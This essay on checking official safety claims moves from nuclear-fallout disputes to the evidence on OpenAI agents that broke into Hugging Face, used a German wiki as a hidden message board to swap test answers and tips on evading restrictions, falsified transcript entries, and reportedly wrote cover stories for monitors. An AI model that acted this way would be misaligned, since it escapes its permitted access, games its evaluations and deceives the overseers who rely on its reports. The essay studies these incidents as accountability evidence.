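The bomb's third stage explained the fallout. If most of the energy came from fission, the bomb would produce hundreds of times as much radioactive debris as the Hiroshima bomb. People could reasonably have assumed that a hydrogen bomb got most of its energy from fusion, which makes no fission products, and so would be fairly clean for its size.

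But Rotblat's conclusion also described a secret weapon. American officials had refused to tell the fishermen's doctors what the ash contained because, they said, its composition could reveal the design. Rotblat had shown that they were right. The doctors wanted the information to treat patients who had breathed and swallowed the ash. Critics of the secrecy could add that the Soviet Union was able to collect debris itself. The United States had detected the first Soviet atomic test from the air in 1949, as Strauss recalled at the start of his own statement.

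A partial release might have met both concerns. The fission products that mattered most to the doctors, such as strontium and iodine, come from every fission weapon, so listing them would have revealed little. The revealing isotope was uranium-237. William Penney later proposed roughly this kind of compromise when he asked Marston to remove two gamma spectra from his paper but left in the iodine readings. It wouldn't have satisfied Rotblat, though, because the uranium showed the public why such bombs contaminated so much land.

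### Lapp's estimate and the official map

Ralph Lapp, another former Manhattan Project physicist, studied the same test for its implications for civil defence. He wanted to know how large an area one such bomb would make uninhabitable. In the extract published as *Civil Defenses Outmoded by New H-Bombs*, Lapp counted three jumps in destructive power: the Hiroshima bomb, which struck about 7 square miles; the hydrogen device tested in 1952, whose blast and heat covered 300; and Bravo's fallout.

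Late in 1954 Lapp published an estimate of the danger from fallout in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Time's *How Fatal Is the Fall-Out* summarised his estimate that a 15-megaton bomb exploded near the ground would give everyone within an area of 4,000 square miles a "serious to lethal dose" in the first day, unless they took shelter or left.

The AEC published its own figures in February 1955. In Strauss (1955), in *The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions*, the contaminated area was cigar-shaped, about 220 miles long and up to 40 miles wide. Within about 7,000 square miles, survival might have depended on prompt evacuation or shelter. A reader can check that the figures agree by treating the cigar as an ellipse:

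$$\frac{\pi}{4}\times 220\times 40\approx 6{,}900\text{ square miles}$$

The inner belt, where the radiation would have threatened nearly everyone who took no precautions, measured 140 miles by 20, or about 2,200 square miles by the same formula. Lapp's estimate of 4,000 square miles falls between the two areas. The categories and exposure times differ, so the comparison is rough, but he plainly had the right scale, and his estimate was, if anything, more cautious than the AEC's.

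The AEC also gave doses for people who stayed outdoors for the first 36 hours.

| Place | Dose over 36 hours (roentgens) |
|---|---|
| 10 miles downwind, inside Bikini Atoll | 5,000 |
| 100 miles, north-western Rongelap Atoll | 2,300 |
| 110 miles, elsewhere in Rongelap Atoll | 2,000 |
| 125 miles, elsewhere in Rongelap Atoll | 1,000 |
| 116 miles, southern Rongelap Atoll | 150 |
| 160 miles, on the axis of the fallout | 500, threatening about half of those exposed |
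| 190 miles, near the outer edge | 300, threatening 5 to 10% |

Radiation at some spots on Rongelap Atoll was fifteen times higher than at others. The people lived in the south, and if the wind had carried the centre of the fallout cloud a little further that way, most of them would probably have died.

This map was also limited, because the fallout missed the task force's measuring rafts. That left 25 measuring points on five atolls, and the AEC calculated much of the outline. The calculations may account for part of the eleven-month delay. Strauss presented the release as advice to Americans who might face a Soviet attack, and maintained that there was no reason to think radioactive material from American tests had created any serious public hazard through food or drink.

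### Working back from a late reading

Japanese scientists boarded the Lucky Dragon about two weeks after fallout landed on it. Most of the radioactivity had decayed by then, so even a modest reading on deck could mean that the first day had been very dangerous. To estimate how dangerous, a scientist needs a rule for how the whole mixture of radioactive material decays.

Fallout contains hundreds of radioactive substances. The short-lived ones dominate at first and then disappear, leaving slower ones behind, so the mixture has no single half-life of the kind that iodine-131 has. For the first few months its dose rate roughly follows

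$$R(t)=R_1\,t^{-1.2}$$

where *t* is the number of hours since the explosion and *R*₁ is the dose rate at one hour. Every sevenfold increase in time reduces the rate about tenfold.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone measures 0.1 roentgen an hour on the deck after 14 days, which is 336 hours. Then

$$R_1=0.1\times 336^{1.2}\approx 107.5\text{ roentgens an hour}$$

A man who was on the boat from hour 3.5 until day 14 would have received the sum of the dose rates in between:

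$$\int_{3.5}^{336}107.5\,t^{-1.2}\,dt=5\times 107.5\left(3.5^{-0.2}-336^{-0.2}\right)\approx 250\text{ roentgens}$$

He would have received more than half of this dose by the end of the first day. On the AEC's scale, 300 roentgens over 36 hours would threaten the lives of 5 to 10% of people, though the body tolerates a dose somewhat better spread over two weeks.

The estimate of 250 roentgens depends on several assumptions. The calculation treats all the ash as landing at hour 3.5, but according to the Nuclear Museum, ash began to reach the boat after about an hour and a half and kept falling for some hours. If all of it had landed by 1.5 hours, the dose would be about 330 roentgens. Changing the exponent from 1.2 to 1.1 lowers the original estimate to about 195 roentgens, and changing it to 1.3 raises it to about 330. The calculation also assumes that the man spent the whole voyage in the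 same radiation as the meter. He received less if he slept in a cleaner spot below deck, and more if the crew washed ash overboard before the boat reached port, because the late reading would then be too low.

Japanese doctors who followed the crew later estimated their external doses at roughly 170 to 600 rad. The figure of 250 falls inside that range, which supports the method but doesn't confirm any one man's dose, especially since 0.1 was an invented reading. The range also allows a check on Strauss's assurance that the fishermen's blood counts were comparable to those of the American weather personnel. Larsen and colleagues estimated that the Americans received about the same dose as the people on Ailingnae, who received 69 rad. Even the lowest estimate for the crew is more than twice that. Early blood counts may have looked similar, but they were a poor guide to how much radiation each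 group had received.

### The islanders' later doses

The Marshall Islanders lived under American administration and were examined by American doctors, so an independent scientist could not have checked the official account of their health as easily as testing the ash on a Japanese boat. Most of the evidence against that account came from the government's own medical programme, over many years.

Conard (1984), in *Late Radiation Effects in Marshall Islanders Exposed to Fallout 28 Years Ago*, gave these estimates for the two days before evacuation:

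| Atoll | Whole body (rem) | Thyroid, adults (rem) | Thyroid, children under 10 (rem) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rongelap | 175 | 335 | 800 to 2,000 |
| Ailingnae | 69 | 135 | 275 to 450 |
| Utirik | 14 | 30 | 60 to 95 |

Some people on Rongelap and Ailingnae vomited in the first days, and their white blood cells and platelets fell to about half the normal level. Many had burns and lost hair.

The AEC's first statement may have been true about burns, because it came out ten days after the explosion and the burns took about two weeks to appear. On 31 March, after they had appeared, Strauss said that none of the 28 weather personnel had burns but did not say whether any of the 236 islanders did. A secret directive had meanwhile set up Project 4.1 to study the fallout's effects on people, according to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70*. Calling the islanders "well and happy" therefore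 left out findings that the medical team was there to record.

He also said that the commander had evacuated the islanders "promptly". The decay rule can be used to estimate how much a delay adds to the radiation dose. If the fallout reached an island at hour 5 and the people left at hour 50, leaving at hour 24 would have spared them about a quarter of their external dose, and leaving before the fallout arrived would have spared them all of it.

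Strauss's medical staff expected no illness, and for almost a decade they seemed mostly right. Then two Rongelap boys who had been one year old at the time of the test stopped growing normally because their thyroids had failed. By 1981, 17 of the 22 Rongelap children who had been under ten in 1954 had developed thyroid nodules, against fewer than 3% of unexposed islanders of the same age. Most nodules were benign. One boy exposed at age one died of leukaemia at 19. Nobody in 1954 could have predicted the thyroid disease with confidence, but doctors who knew the doses had little basis for expecting none.

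The thyroid dose estimates are shaky. They rest on one pooled urine sample from Rongelap, taken 15 days after the exposure. The researchers assumed it contained 0.1% of the iodine-131 that people had taken in. If the true share was 0.05%, the intake was twice as large. They also had to estimate the dose from shorter-lived forms of iodine, which had decayed too far to measure. They thought this dose was two to three times the iodine-131 dose. Conard expected a re-evaluation to raise the estimates. The nodules are much stronger evidence of harm than the dose table, because doctors could count them and compare them with those in people who had been elsewhere that day.

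### The Rainier test and the missing 2,000 miles

On 19 September 1957 the AEC exploded a 1.7-kiloton device, code-named Rainier, about 900 feet under a Nevada mesa. It was the first American test designed to keep its debris underground, so nobody downwind could collect ash from it. The explosion still shook the ground, and how far away instruments could detect the shock had become a political question. If distant instruments could detect underground explosions, the United States and the Soviet Union could police a ban on testing.

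Harold Stassen, who had just resigned as President Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, told a Senate subcommittee on 28 February 1958 that every seismic instrument within 1,000 miles had recorded the test. Six days later the AEC issued a report that gave the maximum detection distance as about 250 miles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Cessation of Nuclear Tests* (1958), a newsletter written within weeks, gives the sequence of events that followed.

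I. F. Stone, who published a small weekly newsletter in Washington, had noticed a discrepancy in the *New York Times* the previous autumn. The paper printed the official view that the explosion would be undetectable beyond a few hundred miles, but ended the article with brief reports that stations in Toronto and, in later editions, Rome and Tokyo had detected it. Stone kept the paper, and when the AEC gave its 250-mile figure, he asked its press office to explain. He then went to see the seismologists at the Coast and Geodetic Survey, an agency of the Commerce Department.

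The Reno News & Review describes Stone's visit to the seismologists in detail, with no sympathy for the AEC. The seismologists doubted the foreign reports that had brought him there, and those reports may have been wrong. But they had records from 19 other stations, including one 1,240 miles away in Fayetteville, Arkansas, and they let him copy the list. They became guarded only when he told them why he wanted it. They didn't know that their routine data contradicted another agency, so they weren't whistleblowers in the usual sense. Stone found the conflict because he looked for the people who kept the readings, who worked for a different part of the government.

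On 10 March the AEC corrected its statement. Stations as far away as Fairbanks, Alaska, 2,320 miles from the test, had recorded the shock. That was more than nine times the distance the AEC first gave. Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, called the error "entirely inadvertent". The chairman of the congressional committee on atomic energy then recalled that AEC officials had told the committee about the Alaskan record in closed hearings in January.

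This shows that the AEC had the correct information before it published the wrong number, though whoever drafted the report may not have known, since a large agency can fail to pass a fact from one office to another. Still, the mistake supported the AEC's opposition to a test ban, and it stood until a reporter asked about it. The Reno article calls it a lie and says it delayed a treaty for years. The second claim is hard to support because the AEC withdrew the statement after four days, even if few newspapers printed the correction.

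Libby made a better argument in a letter to Senator Hubert Humphrey. He pointed out that detecting a tremor is easier than identifying it as a nuclear explosion, and that it wasn't clear whether stations thousands of miles away could make that identification without advance warning. The AEC had announced Rainier beforehand, and a seismologist who knows the minute of an explosion can find a signal that would otherwise pass for noise or a small earthquake. The Alaskan record disproved the 250-mile limit without showing that a country could catch a secret test at 2,000 miles.

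Later evidence supports both parts of this. Time's *Soul-Searching Question* describes how Eisenhower's science advisers used a single 1957 test to estimate that inspectors could fully detect explosions down to five kilotons. One test was weak evidence on which to base a treaty, and the AEC was soon comparing the estimate with newer results. But Time reported that instruments near Tokyo recorded the United States' 1961 Gnome explosion in New Mexico, 6,000 miles away, including the initial outward push of the ground, which helps to distinguish a bomb from an earthquake. The seismologists had again prepared for the test.

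### French Polynesia, forty years later

In the cases described so far, outsiders or other agencies had readings within months. France exploded 41 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over Polynesia between 1966 and 1974, but almost all of the fallout readings stayed in French military files for decades. The short-lived radioactivity had decayed long before the state declassified hundreds of these documents in 2013.

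The old readings had come to affect compensation claims. French law compensates people who were in Polynesia during the tests and later developed certain cancers, unless their dose was below 1 millisievert in a year. The compensation committee takes the doses from tables that the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) calculated in 2006. The committee has described those tables as validated by international experts. But the experts, commissioned by the International Atomic Energy Agency, had said that they assumed the data and calculations to be correct.

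Philippe, Schoenberger and Ahmed (2021), in *Radiation Exposures and Compensation of Victims of French Atmospheric Nuclear Tests*, used declassified records to redo parts of the CEA's dose estimates. They concluded that the CEA might have underestimated the maximum doses from key tests by factors of 2 to 10.

For the first test, Aldebaran, the main problem was drinking water. The CEA's highest estimate for the Gambier Islands assumed that people drank from the village's stream-fed supply, with about 14,000 becquerels per litre 11 hours after the explosion, but many households drank rain collected from their roofs. Philippe and colleagues reconstructed what a household tank would have held. Fallout had deposited 62 million becquerels on each square metre, and 13 millimetres of rain then fell, or 13 litres per square metre, so the runoff contained nearly 4.8 million becquerels per litre. About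 390 litres would have run off a 30-square-metre roof into a 15,000-litre tank. If the tank was half full of clean water, this diluted the runoff about twentyfold, to some 250,000 becquerels per litre, nearly 20 times the figure for the village supply.

Rainwater samples provide a second way to estimate the contamination. A sample from 9 July 1966, a week after the explosion, contained 14,800 becquerels per litre. Corrected back to hour 11, that becomes 420,000 with the −1.2 rule and about 250,000 with the CEA's own decay correction. The results differ by a factor of 1.7, but both are far higher than the figure for the stream. Philippe and colleagues also recalculated the dose from fallout on the ground, for which the CEA had used about half the dose rate measured at the time. Together, the water and ground corrections raise the maximum total dose by about 2.5 times.

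The largest effect on compensation comes from Centaure, a 1974 test whose cloud drifted over Tahiti. The CEA used the fallout that the Mahina monitoring station measured on a single day, 2.5 million becquerels per square metre. The total over several days was 3.4 million, a value another research team independently took from the same documents. To estimate fallout in the capital, Papeete, the CEA multiplied the single-day figure by 0.13. The original 1974 map gave a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for that zone, but the copy in the official 2006 report showed 0.1 to 0.2. Together, the single-day figure and the low scaling factor could make the dose estimates for fallout on the ground and in the air about three times too low.

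These corrections are strong because anyone with the documents can repeat them. The main result, that about 110,000 people could have exceeded the compensation threshold, is less secure. The revised estimate for an adult in Papeete is 0.94 millisieverts, just under the limit of 1, and only the top of its uncertainty range, which reaches 1.10, exceeds that limit. For children aged one to two, the revised figure is 2.03, which is above the limit. Philippe and colleagues' computer model of the cloud predicted only about a tenth of the airborne radioactivity that the Mahina station had measured, so the model is better evidence of where the cloud went than of how much radioactivity it carried. Their calculation makes it difficult to reject a claimant from Tahiti with confidence, but it doesn't establish that every adult there received more than 1 millisievert.

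The French authorities replied mainly in political terms. In July 2021 Geneviève Darrieussecq, the junior defence minister, denied that the state had lied. She may be right, since a CEA analyst could have miscopied a map or stopped at the first day's reading without meaning to deceive anyone. But her denial doesn't settle whether the Mahina figure should be 2.5 million or 3.4 million. President Emmanuel Macron, speaking in Tahiti later that month, said that France owed Polynesia a debt and promised to open the archives, except for documents that could help another country build a bomb.

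## What outsiders can check in AI development

Researchers could redo the French dose estimates for Polynesia because the state had kept its readings and eventually released them. Someone who doubts an AI company's safety claim usually has no readings to reanalyze, and often can't examine the AI system either.

Before outside evaluators arrived, OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and even its own researchers could no longer access it. METR therefore could not query the model at all. Restricting access to a model that has just broken into another company is sensible, but it also prevents anyone from repeating the test.

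Even a publicly available model may behave differently from the version its developer tested. In an experiment after the attack, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. A customer who tests ChatGPT and finds nothing wrong therefore learns little about what OpenAI runs internally.

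Companies also withdraw models before outsiders see them. OpenAI said it scrapped the release of its Astra model because the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). Only OpenAI knows what the bar was and how far the model fell short.

Usually, only the developer has the logs. After three incidents of its own, Anthropic told Texas congressman Greg Casar that its products' safeguards would have prevented the behaviour. Casar (2026) replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim while it withheld the logs. Logs may also become less informative. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI's own tests of its Astra model showed a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning can reveal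 about misbehaviour.

Outsiders have had four grades of evidence to work with, listed here from the most checkable to the least.

| Grade | What outsiders can examine | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public traces | Records on servers that the developer doesn't control | Who left them, and why |
| Invited audit | The auditor's published findings | The developer's choice of data, and the auditor's reading of it |
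| Internal documents | Copies of reports, slides or rules | The raw data behind them, and the fairness of the selection |
| Testimony | A person's words, often without a name | Nearly everything else |

The order reflects how far an outsider can test a claim, not how likely the claim is to be true. An anonymous employee may know far more than anyone could learn from a public website.

### Public traces: the wiki posts

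In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (4 September 2026), Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues published about 18,000 posts by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had been doing timed exercises in looking up facts on the web. They were supposed to read the internet without writing to it, but they used a German-language programmers' wiki and other sites to swap answers and advice on evading their restrictions.

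After the Hugging Face attack, the researchers, who had no inside access, searched the internet for signs of other agents, using an AI model to help list the kinds of website worth checking. The wiki stood out because it had received only about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, puts the agents' edits at about 13,000 in the week from 16 June alone. Marston needed a baseline to recognise a contaminated thyroid, and the wiki's edit history provided one here. A moderator had noticed the posts as early as 2 June and cleaned them up as spam.

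The wiki keeps an edit history, so the researchers could rebuild most of the pages the moderator had deleted. They removed personal information and published the data for anyone to download. Willison, a software developer, turned it into a searchable database the same day. The database makes it easy to sort out the different totals in circulation. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives roughly 17,000 posts for the main wiki, while the researchers found 18,000 in total. Senator Richard Blumenthal's (2026) figure of "nearly 20,000" on one German website is too high.

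The download contains only the posts that the researchers believed came from agents, along with the moderator's deletions, and the wiki does not keep very short edits. But a sceptic can check this selection against the wiki's own history, which is not possible with a leaked document or an anonymous quotation.

The data show that automated agents wrote to a public website for weeks, cooperated on their tasks and reacted to people. On 19 June, one agent noticed that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ.

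When the researchers published, they could only infer that the agents belonged to OpenAI. About half of the accounts had names that referred to the company, but anyone can call an account "OpenAIResearcher". Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but so do many other customers. The strongest clue was a series of visits from internet addresses linked to OpenAI. Each clue could be explained another way, but it is unlikely that all of them were coincidences.

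Von Arx and colleagues also inferred that OpenAI had found the message board in June. The first visit from a linked address came on 21 June, and 33 such addresses visited on 26 June. The agents abruptly stopped posting on 22 June, apart from a brief return at the start of July. The visits are good evidence that people at OpenAI looked at the pages, but there is weaker evidence that they shut the agents down, because the posts would also have stopped if the run had ended on schedule. The agents' motives are even harder to determine because their written reasoning remained with OpenAI.

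Testimony supplied some of the missing information. Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, cite two people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode "weeks ago" and kept it quiet. That seems later than June, but the two accounts are compatible, because staff could have seen agents using the wiki before the leaders responsible for incidents understood what it meant. OpenAI admitted in its August report that this had happened with a different, internal message board.

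Willison objected that a cover-up made no sense when the evidence was on the public internet. His point is fair, but the posts had been online for more than two months without anyone outside OpenAI publicly connecting them to the company.

### When OpenAI acknowledged the wiki

OpenAI had two opportunities to mention the wiki before the researchers did. Its technical report of 26 August described agents leaving messages for one another in shared systems since May, and gave a hypothetical example of agents trading answers to test questions. But Von Arx and colleagues note that neither that report nor METR's, published the same day, explicitly mentions the wiki.

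Casar had asked how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission. On 31 August OpenAI replied to questions from Congress. Casar (2026) quotes a footnote in which the company acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026", and complains that the company neither described nor counted them. The dates fit the wiki, but they also fit other incidents that OpenAI had already described in its technical report, such as agents gaining access to the internet on 26 May. The footnote therefore can't count as an acknowledgement of the wiki.

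On 4 September a spokesperson told Reuters that OpenAI could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not been allowed to read, and added that the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the wiki incident in a post on X on 5 September. According to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), the company said that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards and that its disclosure practices needed to expand. Nolan points out that OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the agents' activity. Two days after the post, the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when the report had arrived.

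OpenAI said it had treated the wiki incident as "misalignment", meaning that a system had failed to follow its developers' intentions, and that it had already disclosed similar cases. The Hugging Face episode went through the procedure for security incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts the distinction, since only the Hugging Face episode had security consequences for another company. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the agents had also tried to tamper with the wiki itself, which he considered attempted hacking. OpenAI disagreed, but readers can examine the posts and judge for themselves.

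On 9 September, Fortune (2026) reported that the same group had found agents "seemingly built by OpenAI" acting without authorisation on several more websites. Outsiders again had to work out whose agents they were.

### An invited audit: METR and Redwood at OpenAI

Public traces don't show what happens inside the company. Learning the Hugging Face agents' reasoning required reading their transcripts, and OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research to do so. They spent six days on site over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

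OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the evaluators read was from 7 July or later. They agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they cooperated and what they wrote in their reasoning. OpenAI requested the one on whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The inquiry did not cover the agents' message boards in May, their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the quality of the company's response or whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern.

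METR took no fee, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. Besides making redactions, OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The two sides agreed on wording to mark the cuts, and METR states at the front of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. Readers can't test that statement, but METR is risking its reputation by making it.

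The evaluators used AI assistants to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. The assistants ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and produced over a thousand pages of analysis. One assistant overlooked a large amount of data in an early draft of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which made deceptive acts sound more innocent. METR saw no sign that its assistants were lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

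METR's count of transcripts with falsified entries is close to a measurement. It found 96, or 7%, and treats this as a minimum because the automated search missed some cases that the evaluators knew about. The share of agents interested in tampering with their transcripts depends heavily on the definition of interest. By a strict definition, at least 20% were clearly interested, but earlier searches with looser criteria had given about 50%.

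One of these findings appears to conflict with OpenAI's account. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see, but METR found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI had supplied. The two may have been describing different logs or different runs. However, METR guessed that a grader looking for this kind of cheating would have read transcripts like the ones it had, which makes the conflict harder to dismiss. Someone with access could settle the question by comparing one altered transcript with the monitoring log for the same run.

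METR also tested whether OpenAI had given it enough data. The evaluators picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. That is about as much as a sample of this size can support. If the true share were 97%, the chance of finding all 100 would still be

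$$0.97^{100}\approx 0.05$$

or one in twenty.

Some facts had a second source. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked its own agents to it, and the stolen credentials that OpenAI later found matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. Outsiders also created the test, and they estimate that 30 to 40% of its 898 tasks (about 270 to 360) are impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI reported that its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, so either the estimate is too high or some answers scored as correct on the other tasks came from cheating. Someone with the test and a capable model could investigate which is true without OpenAI's help.

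### Was the access too narrow?

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders in, but argue that the company should not have chosen them or decided what they saw. Casar dismissed the exercise as six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators". The AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared it to a plane-crash inquiry in which the wreckage is already gone and the investigators have days to read thousands of pages.

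METR's account of the data is more favourable to OpenAI than this. The original plan was a single two-day visit, with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out in its drafts that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited the evaluators back twice. On the last visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The evaluators already had some of these. OpenAI also raised the limits on how much analysis they could run, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth.

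The extra data changed the findings. On their earlier visits, the evaluators thought a recurring label in the messages was the name of a project phase. On the third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had been directing much of the other agents' work. Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that their understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" at that point. A report published after two days would have been seriously misleading, even if every transcript in it was genuine.

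OpenAI largely addressed the complaint about depth, but not the one about breadth. The dates under review never changed, and the evaluators could not examine May or most of June. However, several OpenAI researchers told them that the models had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May. METR reported this in a footnote but had no mandate to investigate it. Nine days after METR published, the wiki data provided public evidence for the researchers' remark.

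METR acknowledged with unusual openness that it depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders again. It said these concerns affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its substantive conclusions. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, made the same point more bluntly to Fortune. He said evaluators whose access is entirely at OpenAI's discretion will want to stay on good terms with the company, and he called for dozens of investigators with no relationship to protect. In October OpenAI dismissed a safety researcher who had been in contact with METR, which is unlikely to have made such relationships feel more secure.

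Nobody has shown that these incentives changed a particular finding. METR published plenty that embarrassed OpenAI, and a report written to favor the company would probably have left out the footnote. But the public has few alternatives. The main sources on the reasoning behind the Hugging Face attack were OpenAI and an inquiry whose limits OpenAI had set. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, METR's president told a subcommittee on 30 September that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what people had observed from AI systems (Painter, 2026).

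### Internal documents: Meta

When an insider discloses internal documents, the insider rather than the company chooses what outsiders see. The best-known examples come from Meta and mostly concern social media rather than AI models.

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave tens of thousands of pages of internal material to regulators, Congress and the *Wall Street Journal*. Facebook had told the public that, of the hate speech it removed, its automated systems found about 97% before any user reported it. In one of the documents, staff estimated that the company acted on as little as 3 to 5% of the hate speech on the platform.

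Both figures could be right. Suppose users publish 1,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 40 of them, 39 of which its software found first. The software then found 97.5% of the posts Facebook removed, but Facebook removed only 4% of the total. The public figure was accurate, but many readers would have taken it to mean that little hate speech got through. Facebook replied that the better measure was how often users saw such posts, which it put at about 5 views in 10,000 and falling. That measure is reasonable, but outsiders couldn't check it either.

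Haugen's documents also included research on teenagers. A slide about Instagram read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook published the slides with its own notes and said that the figure applied only to girls who already had such issues, and that the surveys couldn't show that Instagram was the cause. Facebook was right on both points, and it could easily have corrected an insider who quoted the slide without saying which girls the figure covered. The slides gave results without the individual answers, so outsiders could dispute the wording but had no way to recalculate the results.

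Former Meta researchers made further disclosures in September 2025. They and some current employees gave Congress documents and alleged that company lawyers had steered or suppressed research into the risks to children in virtual reality. One of the former researchers, Jason Sattizahn, described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in Meta's virtual reality. Sattizahn said a superior then ordered staff to delete the recording.

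Meta called the allegations a false narrative based on a few examples. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, and that privacy rules require companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. The number of studies doesn't show whether someone deleted this recording, and the privacy rules would justify a deletion, not show that none took place. Without the recording, the most serious allegation in the documents depends on the memories of people who know about the interview.

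A month earlier, Reuters had obtained an internal document containing Meta's rules for its chatbots. Some of the rules permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. The confirmation made the leak hard to dispute, but outsiders couldn't tell from the rules how often the chatbots had such conversations.

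### Testimony from inside the AI companies

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, and that these models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees also feared executives would put profit before safety.

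OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage.

Axios had two dozen sources, so it was probably not relaying one person's grudge. The number is evidence of how widely people share the worry, but not of how often a model escapes its restrictions. Colleagues who talk to each other regularly are also not independent witnesses, though Mills cites people outside the two companies as well.

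Outsiders can check some of the evidence for the account. The firmest evidence is for the claim that the companies hold much stronger models than they sell. An unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can check a proof without seeing the model that wrote it. OpenAI's own tests of Astra support the claim that written reasoning is becoming less revealing, although they concern a released model. OpenAI had also dropped the other Astra model two months earlier because it didn't reliably stay within its authorisation. Axios published no transcript or count to support the claims about cover stories in the most advanced models or the claim that containing them may be impossible.

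An OpenAI staffer quoted in Time made a narrower claim, which has held up better. As Blumenthal quotes it, the staffer said that the Hugging Face attack felt like a big warning shot to outsiders, but that internally "related incidents have been happening for a while". The wiki posts go back to May, and anyone can read them. OpenAI's technical report describes earlier incidents in May and June, including a break-in to one of its own internal services. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Altman, the company's chief executive, said there were more incidents to disclose, none as severe as those already public. So the staffer was right that there had been other incidents, but outsiders still can't check how many there were or whether Altman is right about their severity.

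Four people told Reuters that people inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted their colleagues' attempts to widen the investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged the investigation, and no memo or email has settled the dispute. The claim also became stronger as others repeated it. Reuters attributed it to "people familiar with the matter", without saying that they worked at OpenAI. Three days later, Nolan's summary described them as OpenAI employees whom executives had pressured to keep quiet. Editors can check Reuters's original wording before relying on either version.

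### A measurement like Marston's

No AI insider appears to have published a safety measurement like Marston's yet. Marston's paper gave the amount of iodine, the animals, the places and the method, so another scientist with a radiation counter could have tested sheep from the same district. The hate speech estimate in Haugen's documents comes closest, because it put a number on how well an automated system worked and undercut the impression the official figure gave. But Haugen did not make the estimate herself, and it concerned a content filter rather than an AI agent. Insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic have so far shared warnings and descriptions with the public. The most useful numbers about what OpenAI's agents did came from outsiders who searched the web or accepted an invitation.

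An equivalent could be, for example, the number of runs in which an agent left its test environment, published with the total number of runs, the model version, and enough of the transcripts for someone else to repeat the count. Casar requested part of this when he asked OpenAI how many times its models had obtained unauthorised access to the internet. He listed the question as unanswered in his letter of 2 September.

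### The auditors promised for the end of 2026

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement sets deadlines for voluntary commitments the companies signed in September.

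Such auditors could do more than METR if they can choose the period they examine, read the raw logs of unreleased models and publish without the company's approval. If the company decides all of that in the contract, they will face the same difficulties as METR and also risk losing their fee. The companies have to hire their auditors a month before minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

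## Deciding when to disclose, what to include and whom to tell

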